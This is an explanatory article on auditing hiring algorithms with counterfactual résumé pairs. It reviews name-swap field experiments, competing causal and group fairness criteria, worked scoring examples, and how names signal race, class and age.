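# Testing hiring algorithms with counterfactual résumés: what the tests can and cannot establish about bias

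## What a paired résumé test is and where it comes from

A paired résumé test checks whether a hiring system treats applicants differently because of gender, race or another protected attribute, meaning a characteristic on which the law restricts unequal treatment. An auditor makes two versions of one application that differ only in a signal, the piece of text that suggests the attribute, such as a first name or a pronoun. The auditor then runs both versions, called a counterfactual pair, through the system and compares the results. Social scientists developed the method to study human employers and called it a correspondence study. Researchers now also use it on the software that sorts job applications.

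### From job description to shortlist

A candidate recommendation system scores each application on how well it fits a job description, then sorts the candidates by score. A candidate's place in that order is their rank, and the top places, which the recruiter sees, are the shortlist. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026), for instance, used scores from 0 to 100, pools of 41 to 65 résumés and a shortlist of five. Rank depends on everyone else's score as well as the candidate's own, so losing one point can drop a candidate several places when scores are close together but may not change their rank when scores are far apart.

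Most of these systems get their scores from one of two kinds of model. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system embeds the job description and each résumé separately, then measures how closely the two vectors line up, usually by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a is the résumé's vector, b is the job's vector, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, with two-number vectors, a job at (3, 4) and a candidate at (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while a candidate at (4, 0) gets 12/20, or 0.6. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) uses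 a language model to condense each résumé into fields such as role, skills and education before the embedding.

The other kind is a language model, which has learned from a large body of text to follow written instructions, so a developer can ask it for a judgment in many ways. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, supplied the job requirements, a résumé and an interview transcript and asked for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked for a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen. The tests in *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) include asking a model to pick the stronger of two résumés and to rank four.

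Large systems often use both embedding models and language models. An embedding model can rank tens of thousands of résumés with little computation, while a language model needs more for each résumé, so the embedding model makes a first cut and the language model reorders what is left. In *ConFit v3* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the language model receives only the top 20 résumés. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for LinkedIn's search for people and jobs, with business rules applied at the end. For an auditor, this means that a name can hurt a candidate at the first cut, and even an unbiased language model cannot correct that because it never receives the résumé.

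### One pair

Suppose that fifty people apply for an accounting job. The auditor takes one of the applications, from a bookkeeper with eight years' experience, and makes two copies. One has "Emily Walsh" at the top and the other "Lakisha Washington". The Emily copy scores 78 and comes fourth. The Lakisha copy scores 75 and comes seventh. With a shortlist of five, the recruiter would see Emily and would not see Lakisha. (The numbers are invented.)

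The auditor puts one copy into the pool, notes its score and rank, and then replaces it with the other, so the two copies never compete with each other. The remaining forty-nine candidates keep their scores. Ul Haq and colleagues built their test this way.

Both copies list the same jobs, schools and software skills, so qualifications cannot explain the three-point difference. The name might, but some language models give an identical résumé a different score on a second run, and that variation alone could explain the difference. A single pair also cannot show whether the system reacted to "Lakisha" in particular, to names common among Black women, or to any change of name. Auditors therefore need many pairs and many names, and they need to know how much scores vary when nothing relevant has changed.

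### The experiments on human employers

Researchers developed the method because survey data contain much less information about workers than their employers had. A gap in hiring between Black and white workers might therefore reflect something that employers saw but the survey didn't record. American researchers had tried to get around this problem by sending matched pairs of actors to real job interviews, but the actors knew the purpose of the study, and coaching could not make two people identical. British researchers had used written applications since at least 1970, though some of them gave the minority applicant a different education.

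The best-known study of this type is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan. Between July 2001 and May 2002, they sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago. The jobs were in sales, administrative support, clerical work and customer service. Most ads received two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. Within each pair, the researchers randomly assigned one résumé a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively African-American name. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records and dropped any that people in a Chicago street survey did not link to the expected race. They set up voicemail boxes to receive employers' replies.

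Employers called back 9.65 percent of the applicants with white names and 6.45 percent of those with African-American names. Having a white name thus led to 50 percent more callbacks, about the same benefit as eight more years of work experience.

Each ad received four different résumés, because an employer who received the same one under two names would have become suspicious. The study therefore compared averages. The same résumé went to different ads, sometimes with a white name and sometimes with an African-American one, so that over thousands of applications the résumés in the two groups showed equally good qualifications.

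Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that employers must have been using race, because employers who ranked résumés on quality alone would have called both groups equally often. They wrote that this matches the legal definition of discrimination. They also acknowledged that a callback is not a job offer, that some employers may not have noticed the names, and that newspaper ads are only one way of finding work. Fifteen years later, in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) added that an average gap across many employers did not show that any one firm was at fault.

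Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, designed a much larger experiment to deal with that last problem. They chose 108 large companies and aimed to apply to 125 entry-level vacancies at each, all in different counties. A vacancy normally received four pairs of applications, each with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. They sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 jobs. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1 percent of the applicants with white names and 23.0 percent of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points, or 9 percent of the Black rate.

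Kline and colleagues sent enough applications to each company that they could also test firms individually. They identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, allowing for an expected 5 percent of false positives among them. Those 23 accounted for nearly 40 percent of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women heard back equally often on average, but firms varied widely, with some favoring men and others favoring women. Kline and colleagues took their results as evidence of nationwide patterns of unequal treatment at particular companies, strong enough to help a regulator choose which companies to investigate. They were less sure that such statistics would win a lawsuit on their own.

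### What changes when the tested party is software

Mullainathan compared the 2004 study to a "complex covert operation" that ran for months before it produced a single data point. He had also helped uncover racial bias in an algorithm that allocates health care. That study took only desk work, because his team could in effect run the same query on the algorithm hundreds of thousands of times.

Software doesn't retain information from earlier applications unless someone sets it up to, so an auditor can submit two résumés that are identical except for the name. A human employer would notice the duplicate. The auditor can also submit one copy repeatedly to see how much its score varies. Large tests are easier to run on software, too. Gao and colleagues put 24,024 Black–white pairs through each of fourteen language models, several times as many applications per model as Bertrand and Mullainathan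 sent to all their employers together.

An auditor can also ask for the score. Callbacks are a coarse measure because many ads produce none. In the 2004 experiment, nobody got a callback from 83 percent of the ads, and those ads provide almost no information about who was preferred. A score from 0 to 100 can show a difference in nearly every pair, but some of those differences have no practical effect. *Can AI Judge You?* reports that a language model may change a résumé's score without changing its shortlist recommendation.

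These advantages depend on access. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that software should make discrimination easier to prove, because one can ask how a decision would have changed if one feature of the applicant had been different. They add that this requires someone to store the system and its training data and open them to examination. An outsider without that access still has to send applications and wait for callbacks.

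The field experiments recorded what real employers did at the end of their hiring process, whatever mix of people and software was behind it. A test of the software covers only the score or the shortlist, before a recruiter has read anything. Researchers also often test a system they built themselves. Gaebler and colleagues, for example, used real applications to a Texas school district, but as far as they knew, the district had no algorithm for evaluating applicants.

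### Direct discrimination, indirect discrimination and the impact ratio

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute; the nearest term in US law is disparate treatment. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that burdens one group without sufficient justification; the nearest US term is disparate impact. Kline and colleagues give an example of each from lawsuits that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission brought in 2019. Staff at two branches of a retail chain had allegedly told a man that the company did not consider men for sales jobs. A trucking company used a physical abilities test that, according to the commission, had a disparate impact on women. Swapping names on an application could expose the retailer's policy, but it would not detect the trucking test's effect on women, because both copies of the application would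 carry the same test result.

The impact ratio, a common measure of unequal outcomes, is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a system shortlists 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. In a real applicant pool, the ratio depends on both the system and who applied. Gaebler and colleagues found some signs of disparities among 801 candidates for teaching jobs, but could not tell whether the model or real differences in qualifications had produced them, so they used a paired test to find out. The callback rates from the 2004 study give a ratio of 0.67, and because names were assigned at random, that ratio is not confounded by differences in qualifications.

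### Three claims to keep apart

People who report paired tests tend to conflate three claims. The weakest is that the output changes, in any direction, when the signal changes (sensitivity). A stronger claim is that one group does worse on average across the pairs (a directional difference). The strongest is that this difference is unfair discrimination. Evidence for a weaker claim is not enough to establish a stronger one.

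Measuring sensitivity requires comparing the effect of the signal with the system's ordinary variation. Sensitivity can be large even when no group gains an advantage, as a simulation in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) shows. The researchers tested a type of embedding search on pools in which every candidate had the same name, then replaced that name throughout the pool with one associated with another race. In pools of fifty, 77 percent of the candidates changed rank, and the top candidate changed in 45.5 percent of trials. Since everyone in a pool had the same name before and after the change, these numbers cannot show an advantage for either group.

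To detect a directional difference, an auditor has to record which applicant in each pair was favored, over enough pairs that luck is an unlikely explanation. In the 2004 experiment, 8.4 percent of employers favored the white applicants and 3.5 percent favored the African-American ones. A test that recorded only whether applicants were treated differently would have missed that imbalance. Looking only at the overall gap can also hide differences in treatment. The gender gap in 2022 was roughly zero overall, but some firms favored men and others favored women. A single piece of software could similarly favor men for some occupations and women for others.

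Calling the difference unfair discrimination requires an argument about what the numbers mean. In making theirs, Bertrand and Mullainathan considered whether employers might be reacting to the social class that a name suggests. They compared callbacks with the education of mothers who had given their babies those names and found little support for the idea. They also considered whether employers aiming for a target share of Black interviewees could have produced the gap, and judged it unlikely. The argument also rests on the premise, stated by Gaebler and colleagues, that two otherwise identical people from different groups should receive similar decisions. This is a moral and legal position that paired tests cannot establish, however many pairs they include.

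Ul Haq and colleagues found that one very stable model scored résumés marked female 0.12 points higher, out of 100, than the same résumés marked male. The difference is statistically significant. Testing more pairs would measure the gap more precisely, but whether a gap this small wrongs anyone depends on the standard of fairness the auditor has chosen.

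## Deciding which differences would count as unfair

Reasonable standards of fairness can lead to opposite verdicts on the same system. Under one standard, a score must stay the same when only the name changes. Another requires the system to make up for disadvantages an applicant faced earlier in life, which can mean giving different scores to résumés that differ only in the name. An auditor has to choose a standard before testing, because choosing one after seeing the results would allow the auditor to choose the verdict too.

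### Changing the name or changing the history

A name swap directly tests the input-swap criterion:

f(x, a) = f(x, a′)

Here f is the scoring system, a and a′ are two versions of the signal, such as a woman's name and a man's name, and x is the rest of the application. The equation must hold for every application. If scores vary between runs, f gives the average score. An auditor can check the equation by running the system, without any theory of how gender shapes careers.

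A system that never receives the signal passes automatically. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, pointed out that such a system can still be unfair, because other features may carry the same information. They proposed a criterion called counterfactual fairness, under which a prediction about a person must be the same as it would have been had the person belonged to another group. In symbols:

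P( Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a ) = P( Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a )

A is the protected attribute, X the other recorded features and Ŷ the system's output. U stands for unrecorded background causes, such as talent. A←a′ means setting the attribute to a′ and updating everything it affects. Both probabilities are conditional on the actual person's features and group, X = x and A = a, and they must be equal for every output y and every other group a′.

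To work out the right-hand side for a woman applying for a job, we first infer the background causes that would explain her actual application. We then change her gender, work out which features of the application would have been different, and score the new application. (Whether it makes sense to speak of changing a person's gender is a separate question.) The name swap changes only a, whereas this procedure also changes every part of x that gender affected. The procedure therefore needs a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature arises from the others.

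An invented example separates the two criteria. Suppose that only women take career gaps, and that a woman who took one would not have done so as a man. Gender has no effect on years of experience. System A gives each candidate

60 + 2 × years of experience − 6 for a career gap

A woman with ten years' experience and a gap scores 60 + 20 − 6 = 74. The same application still scores 74 under a man's name, so System A satisfies the input-swap criterion. But if she had been a man, she would have had no gap and scored 80, so System A violates counterfactual fairness.

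System B uses the same formula but gives women with a gap their 6 points back. The woman now scores 80, the same as the man she would have been, so System B satisfies counterfactual fairness. But it fails the name swap, because the score drops to 74 when the auditor puts a man's name on her application.

| | Her application | Her application under a man's name | The man she would have been |
|---|---|---|---|
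| System A: deducts 6 for a gap | 74 | 74 | 80 |
| System B: gives women the 6 back | 80 | 74 | 80 |
| System C: ignores gaps | 80 | 80 | 80 |

System C passes both tests, and an auditor might well recommend it. But it works here only because gender changes nothing except the gap. Suppose the gap also left the woman with two fewer years of experience. Had she been a man, she would have had twelve years of experience and scored 84 under System C instead of 80. To close that difference, the system would have to stop counting experience or credit women with the missing years, and a system that credited only women would fail the name swap.

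Kusner and colleagues prove a related point with a car insurer. In their example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Write the preference for red cars as X = αA + βU and the accident rate as Y = γU, where A is race and U is aggressiveness. An insurer that predicts accidents from the color of the car will overcharge that group. If the insurer instead fits a linear model to both color and race, the prediction becomes

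Ŷ = (γ/β)(X − αA) = γU

The model subtracts the part of the color preference that comes from race, which leaves only aggressiveness. It satisfies counterfactual fairness, but it needs race as an input to do so. An auditor who changed the customer's recorded race but kept the car the same would see the price change.

### Which causes to allow

Counterfactual fairness in this form rules out every influence of gender on the result, including some that many people find harmless. The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) reports that, among 4,526 applicants, the university admitted 45.5 percent of the men and 30.4 percent of the women. Women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most of their applicants. If a rejected woman had been a man, she might have applied to a less competitive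 department and been admitted, so these admissions fail counterfactual fairness. Chiappa and Gillam nevertheless consider it fair for gender to affect admission through the choice of department.

Path-specific criteria handle such cases by sorting the routes from an attribute to a decision into allowed and forbidden ones. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) calls a feature a "resolving variable" if the attribute affects it in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. Department choice would be one. The paper describes two starting points, skeptical and benevolent. A skeptic forbids every route from gender to the decision unless it passes through a resolving variable. A benevolent auditor allows every route unless it passes through a feature the analyst has labeled a proxy, such as a name. If nobody has labeled career gaps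 either way, the skeptic will object to System A's deduction and the benevolent auditor will accept it.

In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) apply the idea to hiring by asking what would have happened to a woman had she been a man but kept the qualifications she has as a woman. They write this as Y(G = 1, C(G = 0)), where G = 1 means male and C stands for the characteristics that matter for the job. They find support in a 1996 opinion by a US appeals court, which asked whether an employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same." Changing only the name on a résumé comes close to this comparison.

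This approach also splits the total effect of gender into parts. Under System A, the career gap accounts for the whole 6-point difference between the woman and the man she would have been, and gender has no direct effect. Under System B, the gap lowers her score by 6 points and her gender directly raises it by 6, so the total effect is zero. A name swap measures only the direct effect. An auditor who runs one on System A and reports "no gender bias" has, in effect, treated career gaps and everything else on the résumé as fair reasons for a difference in score.

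An employer can remove a forbidden effect by correcting the affected feature rather than discarding it. Chiappa and Gillam's method estimates what the feature would have been if gender had not influenced it along the forbidden route, keeps whatever is particular to the individual, and scores the corrected application.

Data alone cannot settle which routes are acceptable. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that two different causal stories can produce identical statistics about the attribute, the features, the outcomes and the predictions, even though only one involves discrimination as they define it. Which routes are acceptable also depends on the job. Nabi and Shpitser note that a fitness test may be appropriate for construction work but not for accounting. Kusner and colleagues accept the Berkeley result on the assumption that applicants controlled which department they chose. People will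 disagree about whether a career gap is a choice in that sense. A mother may have decided to stay at home, but from options that a father in the same family would not have faced.

Deciding which differences are unfair depends on facts about causes as well as on values. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) warns that ideas of fairness that conflict with the real causal relationships can lead to undesirable outcomes. If most career gaps came from layoffs that affected men and women equally, a correction like System B's would compensate women for a disadvantage that men shared.

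### Four positions

The argument for ignoring the attribute is that nobody should lose a job because of a name. The rule is easy to state, and when a system fails the test, the applicant has a concrete complaint that the same application would have scored higher under another name. Applying the rule doesn't require agreement on a causal model. It also protects individuals, not only groups. As Kusner and colleagues warn, opposite effects on different people can cancel out in an average, so an auditor should report both the average gap and the flip rate, which is the share of pairs in which only one version reaches the shortlist. The main weakness is that a system can satisfy the rule and still pass on every disadvantage that has already shaped people's résumés, as System A does.

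People who want to correct for unequal histories want the system to separate ability from opportunity, since a résumé reflects both. Kusner and colleagues tried this with survey data on 21,790 US law students. They wanted to predict first-year grades, but believed that race and sex had biased those grades, as well as college grades and entrance exam scores. In one version, they predicted each student's college grades and exam score from race and sex, then used only the differences between the actual and predicted results to predict first-year grades. This was less accurate. The root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical size of a mistake, rose from 0.873 for a model with all the data to 0.918.

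Such corrections rest on assumptions that no experiment can fully check. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, illustrates this with a system that scores people by their percentile within their own group, so that a woman at the 90th percentile of women gets the same score as a man at the 90th percentile of men. Men and women then have identical distributions of scores, but nobody knows whether that woman would have reached the 90th percentile as a man, because nobody appears in the data as both. Silva, who helped devise counterfactual fairness, concludes that equal group results do not guarantee it.

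Correction may also fail to help candidates. A university may admit a student after allowing for a disadvantage, and the same disadvantage may then cause the student to fail. Silva takes this concern seriously but replies that such students are more likely to fail, not certain to. An institution could use an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases and then rank the rest by the corrected one. It could also take on more of the burden of failure, for example by letting struggling students transfer quickly to a program that suits them better. An employer could offer similar support after hiring, though a scoring system cannot provide it.

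Equalizing group outcomes, often called demographic parity, means selecting the same share of each group. An auditor can check this by counting, which can expose a requirement like the trucking company's physical test. The check doesn't depend on past records of who was a good employee, which may reflect discrimination.

However, equal hiring rates can hide unequal treatment. Nabi and Shpitser invented a case involving criminal convictions, a protected characteristic in some US states. The employer hires 20 percent of men without a conviction and 6 percent of men with one. For women, the figures are 5 percent and 1 percent. A conviction cuts anyone's chances by at least 70 percent. But because the employer prefers men, and 99 percent of the men in this pool have convictions but only 1 percent of the women do, it hires 5.95 percent of people with convictions and 5.15 percent of people without.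 An auditor who looked only at the impact ratio would miss the penalty. Adding or removing the conviction on otherwise identical applications would reveal it.

The remaining position is that employers should reward only what makes someone good at the job. One formal version, equality of opportunity, requires a system to select the same share of the qualified people in each group. This fits the purpose of screening applicants, but it requires a trustworthy measure of who is qualified. Kusner and colleagues show how such a measure can fail with an example from policing. Police make more arrests where they patrol more heavily, so a model trained on arrest records will overestimate crime in those neighborhoods. Performance ratings from a biased manager could mislead a hiring model in the same way. Applying the merit position to career gaps requires first finding out whether people who took one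 do the job less well. If they do, the position supports System A's deduction even though the gap is a consequence of gender.

### Whether causal criteria make decisions worse

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, judge causal fairness criteria by their results. They simulate a college with 100,000 applicants. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect academic preparation and test scores, and the college sees only race and the test score. The people with a stake in admissions all want more graduates, and they value diversity to different degrees or not at all. For each criterion, Nilforoshan and colleagues calculate the best policy it permits. Each time, they find another policy that would produce both more graduates and a more diverse class. Everyone with a stake would prefer that policy, so economists would call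 the permitted one "strongly Pareto dominated." They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, this happens for almost every possible population of applicants, except with one of the weaker criteria.

Under counterfactual fairness, the college in this example must admit everyone with the same probability, regardless of their scores. The applicant with the highest chance of admission must have a chance equal to the average for the people she might have been in the other racial group. If she might have had any test score there, that average covers everyone in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does, so everyone in the other group must have this highest chance. Everyone else in her own group must also have a chance equal to an average over the other group, so their chance is the same too.

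The lottery depends on the assumption that a change of race could lead to any test score. If race shifted every score by exactly c points, a cutoff c points lower for the disadvantaged group would satisfy the criterion. System B similarly depends on a gap lowering a score by a known amount, 6 points, which it adds back. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such constant effects to be rare. Decisions can also depend on features that the attribute does not affect, but there may be very few of them. In the career-gap example, System B can still use years of experience. In a variant of the admissions example, the only such feature is age, so the college would have to admit people by age and ignore their test scores.

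In response to other critics, Silva argues that counterfactual fairness limits predictions, while a decision can combine a prediction with other aims, such as a minimum intake from a certain background. This matters here because Nilforoshan and colleagues apply the criterion to the decision itself. The distinction is a weaker defence in résumé screening, where the five highest scores may simply become the shortlist. A defender of the criterion could also question the proof's measures, which are the number of graduates and diversity. Someone who believes that applicants have a right to a decision free of the effects of race may not accept that better totals override that right.

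The same conflict arises with the name swap. The policies that Nilforoshan and colleagues find efficient may use a different cutoff for each group. The college would then admit a candidate whose score lies between the cutoffs if the application listed one race, and reject the same candidate if it listed the other. An auditor using the input-swap criterion would have to call that policy unfair, even if it led to more graduates and more diversity.

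### One rejected candidate in the Adult dataset

An audit from August 2026 shows how a prior choice of standard can determine the verdict on an individual. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, sets out to establish whether protected attributes changed a particular hiring decision. The method first divides the features into merit, which a fair system may use, and protected attributes with their proxies, which must not drive the outcome. It then "neutralizes" the protected set by giving each of those features the value of the privileged group, scores the candidate again and calculates

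Δ = s(x) − s(x*)

where s(x) is the original score and s(x*) the score after neutralizing. A negative Δ means that the protected features lowered the score. If the change carries the candidate across the cutoff, the method flags the decision.

Barach tried this on the Adult dataset, a set of US census records that researchers often use to study fairness. The dataset contains no job applications, but Barach trained a model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year and treated a positive prediction as advancing in a hiring process. Barach put sex, race and being over forty in the protected set, and counted education, weekly working hours and class of employment as merit.

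One rejected candidate scored 28.1, but with sex, race and age neutralized, the score rose to 66.3, enough to advance. Barach concludes that the system rejected a qualified candidate because of protected proxies. The calculation shows that the model responds to sex, race and age, but it supports calling the candidate qualified only if education, hours and class of employment measure merit.

Weekly hours are open to the same dispute as career gaps. If women do fewer hours of paid work because they do more unpaid care, an auditor who wants to correct for unequal histories would neutralize hours too. Some women whose rejections the audit now treats as fair might then count as victims of bias. Age could instead be reclassified from a proxy to merit. Barach treats it as a proxy in the Adult data but as merit in a second test, which uses the COMPAS dataset on predicting reoffending. If age counted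 as merit in both tests, the audit would no longer attribute its effect on the rejected candidate to bias.

Chiappa and Gillam had used the same census data and sorted the features differently.

| Feature | Barach | Chiappa and Gillam |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Protected | Protected; direct effect unfair |
| Race | Protected | Left out |
| Age | Proxy | Background feature, not corrected |
| Marital status | Left out | Effect of sex through it unfair |
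| Education | Merit | Fair, except where sex affects it through marital status |
| Weekly hours | Merit | Fair, except where sex affects them through marital status |

Barach says that the method needs no causal model, only the ability to run the system. That is true of the calculation, but the division into merit and proxy determines which effects of gender the audit ignores. Counterfactual fairness makes that choice explicit, through a causal model and a choice of the routes by which gender is allowed to affect the decision.

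The explanation for the rejected candidate also leaves part of the score change unaccounted for. It attributes 9.83 points to sex, 7.16 to age and 4.52 to race, about 21.5 in total, but the score changed by 38.1. The itemized figures come from a simpler linear model, which, as Barach acknowledges, may not fully describe a non-linear system. The gap could matter to the candidate. If the cutoff were 50, for instance, another 21.5 points would raise the score only to 49.6.

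The choice of baseline also needs checking. The method flagged 8.0 percent of the Adult decisions, but neutralizing would have turned a rejection into an advance in only 0.90 percent of all decisions. The other flagged candidates had advanced and would have been rejected. Since neutralizing gives everyone the privileged group's values, this can happen only if at least one of those values lowers the score.

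Barach reports that the size of Δ identifies the flagged decisions with an area under the curve of 0.963, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But a flag means that the same neutralizing step changed the decision, so this accuracy isn't evidence that the features were in the right categories. Reversing all the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio for sex from 0.078 to 0.449, which still leaves women far behind men. Barach attributes the remaining gap to "proxy leakage," meaning that education and hours are correlated with the protected attributes. An auditor who accepted the original categories could call the same gap a difference in merit.

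### Writing the standard down

Before the first run, an auditor can list the features that the protected attribute may have affected and record which of them the employer may still use, and why. In a plain name swap, the name must make no difference, and the system may use everything else. The report should then say that the test treats career gaps, for example, as acceptable grounds for a lower score. Where people disagree about a feature, an auditor with enough access can run the analysis once with the feature allowed and once with it disallowed, and publish both results.

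The auditor also needs to decide how large a difference to tolerate. Nabi and Shpitser's method does this by setting upper and lower limits on the forbidden effect. Ul Haq and colleagues measured a gap of 0.12 points out of 100, which would fail a limit of zero but pass a limit of one point. An auditor who sets the limit only after seeing the gap can therefore choose whether the algorithm passes.

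## Choosing what to change in the résumé, and what the change stands for

After settling on a standard of fairness, an auditor chooses which signal to change. Some signals are explicit statements of the attribute, and others are only clues to it. Most are also clues to something else about the applicant.

### The available signals

| Signal | Example of a change | What else may change with it |
|---|---|---|
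| Explicit line | "Gender: Male" becomes "Gender: Female" | Little, but the line itself is unusual and draws attention to gender |
| Pronouns and titles | "he" becomes "she", "Mr." becomes "Ms." | Little, but many résumés contain neither |
| Grammatical gender | French "consultant" becomes "consultante" | Many words, and so their overlap with the job description |
| Name | "Emily Walsh" becomes "Lakisha Washington" | Apparent class, age and national origin |
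| Membership | A women's society replaces a general one | The size and standing of the group, and what leading it involved |
| College | A historically Black college replaces another college | Selectivity, location and teaching |

An explicit line leaves no doubt about the attribute, but a system may respond differently to a statement than to a name. Ul Haq and colleagues tested both by adding one line, either a name or a stated origin, to the top of résumés that contained no name. Compared with a stated North American origin, a stated African origin raised the score from JEV, a model that returns scores without generating text, by 0.37 points out of 100. African names raised it by only 0.11 points compared with North American names. Stating a Middle Eastern origin raised the score by 0.15 points, while Middle Eastern names made no significant difference. American applicants rarely state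 their origin on a résumé, so the results for names are a better guide to what happens to them.

Pronouns and titles carry less extra information than names, but people seldom write about themselves in the third person. Gaebler and colleagues found such references in their interview transcripts, where teachers quoted students or colleagues talking about them, and changed them along with the names. Combining signals makes the attribute clearer, but the auditor then can't tell which signal affected the score.

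Changing a candidate's gender alters more of a résumé in some languages than in others. For *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) built 669 pairs of freelancer profiles in five languages. A French profile that began "Je suis un consultant expérimenté" became "Je suis une consultante expérimentée", with the same skills and projects. English profiles often stayed almost the same, because English marks gender in few words besides pronouns. Rankings changed far more in French, Spanish and German than in English. The stable English rankings are weak evidence of fairness, since the two English versions hardly differed.

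The larger changes in French are also hard to interpret. If a job description asks for a "consultant", the masculine profile repeats that word and the feminine one doesn't, so a system could favor the masculine profile simply because its wording is closer. A woman who describes herself in the feminine would still lose places, but because the system handles word endings poorly rather than because it associates men with competence. Jouanneau and colleagues define their measure narrowly, as sensitivity to masculine and feminine word forms. They warn that good results on it are not evidence that a model is fair, since it leaves out names, career gaps, occupational stereotypes and non-binary identities.

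Listing a historically Black college or a women's college on a résumé can signal the applicant's race or gender, but it also gives information about their education. Gaebler and colleagues therefore replaced the real colleges with one of three Texas universities, all with similar rankings and large, diverse student bodies. They assigned these at random, regardless of the applicant's assigned race or gender. This kept the college from contradicting the race or gender signaled by the name, but it also meant that their test could not detect a penalty for attending a historically Black college. Detecting that penalty requires a separate comparison between historically Black colleges and other colleges that are otherwise as similar as possible.

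### What a name suggests besides race

*How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) tested whether people read names the way researchers intend. Gaddis used New York State birth records to find first names that were more common among the children of Black mothers or of white mothers. Between September 2014 and August 2015, 7,881 people completed an online survey in which they wrote the race or ethnicity they associated with twenty first names. Some saw the first names alone and others saw them with surnames.

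Respondents identified the Black first names as Black 82.5 percent of the time when the surname was typically Black and 66.5 percent of the time when it was typically white. The rates also varied widely by first name. More than 95 percent of respondents identified DaShawn and Tanisha as Black when the surname matched, but fewer than 65 percent did so for Bria and Jasmine.

Much of this variation was associated with the education of the mothers who chose the names. About 92 percent of the boys with each of the names DaQuan and Jabari had Black mothers, but only 12.8 percent of the mothers who chose DaQuan had attended college, compared with 56.8 percent of those who chose Jabari. Gaddis divided the Black names into quarters by mothers' education. Respondents identified the names as Black 91.8 percent of the time in the quarter with the least educated mothers and 59.5 percent of the time in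 the quarter with the most educated.

If auditors keep only the names that people reliably identify as Black, they keep mostly names from less educated families, so a clearer signal of race tends to be a stronger signal of class as well. Adding names like Jabari reduces the class difference but weakens the racial signal.

In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) found that readers infer class from names. They ran five surveys with 11,530 respondents and 1,000 combinations of first names and surnames. Respondents guessed that people with Black names had less education and lower incomes than people with white or Asian names, and they placed people with Hispanic names lower still. When one survey also stated each person's education, respondents still assigned Black names a lower class than white names if both people had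 a high school education or both had a bachelor's degree from a state university. An Ivy League degree narrowed the gap considerably but did not close it. Two résumés that list equal qualifications may therefore still lead readers to assume different class backgrounds.

Crabtree and colleagues question Bertrand and Mullainathan's use of mothers' education to argue against a class explanation, because people often misjudge economic conditions and what readers infer from a name may not match the facts about who uses it. They acknowledge that their own evidence is limited because they asked respondents to think about class, which a recruiter skimming a résumé may never do.

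Neither kind of evidence establishes what a piece of software has learned. An auditor can ask a language model Crabtree and colleagues' questions about what levels of education and income it associates with each name, then look for Black and white names with similar answers. Some names matched in this way for human respondents, who placed a few Black names above the middle class and a few white names below it, but the two groups of names overlapped very little.

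Whether to match names on class depends on what the auditor wants to measure. Crabtree and colleagues describe two positions. In the first, class is part of how racial discrimination works, because an employer who rejects a Black applicant after assuming they are poor has discriminated by race. Matching names on class would then remove some of what the auditor is looking for. In the second, class is a confounder, and only names matched on class can isolate race. Crabtree and colleagues point out that the second position assumes that perceiving someone as Black doesn't itself lead people to perceive them as poorer. They think the right choice depends on the study, and suggest varying race and class independently, so that each race appears with signs of both higher and lower class. If the racial gap shrinks when the résumé signals higher class, assumptions about class probably account for part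 of it.

Names also suggest age and origin. A name that was fashionable in 1950 makes an applicant sound older than one that became popular in 2000. Ul Haq and colleagues tried to control for age by asking a language model for names common among people born between 1970 and 2000. Broad categories can also hide opposite effects. The study's "Asian" category had two East Asian and two South Asian names, so a system that favored one pair and penalized the other could show no average effect.

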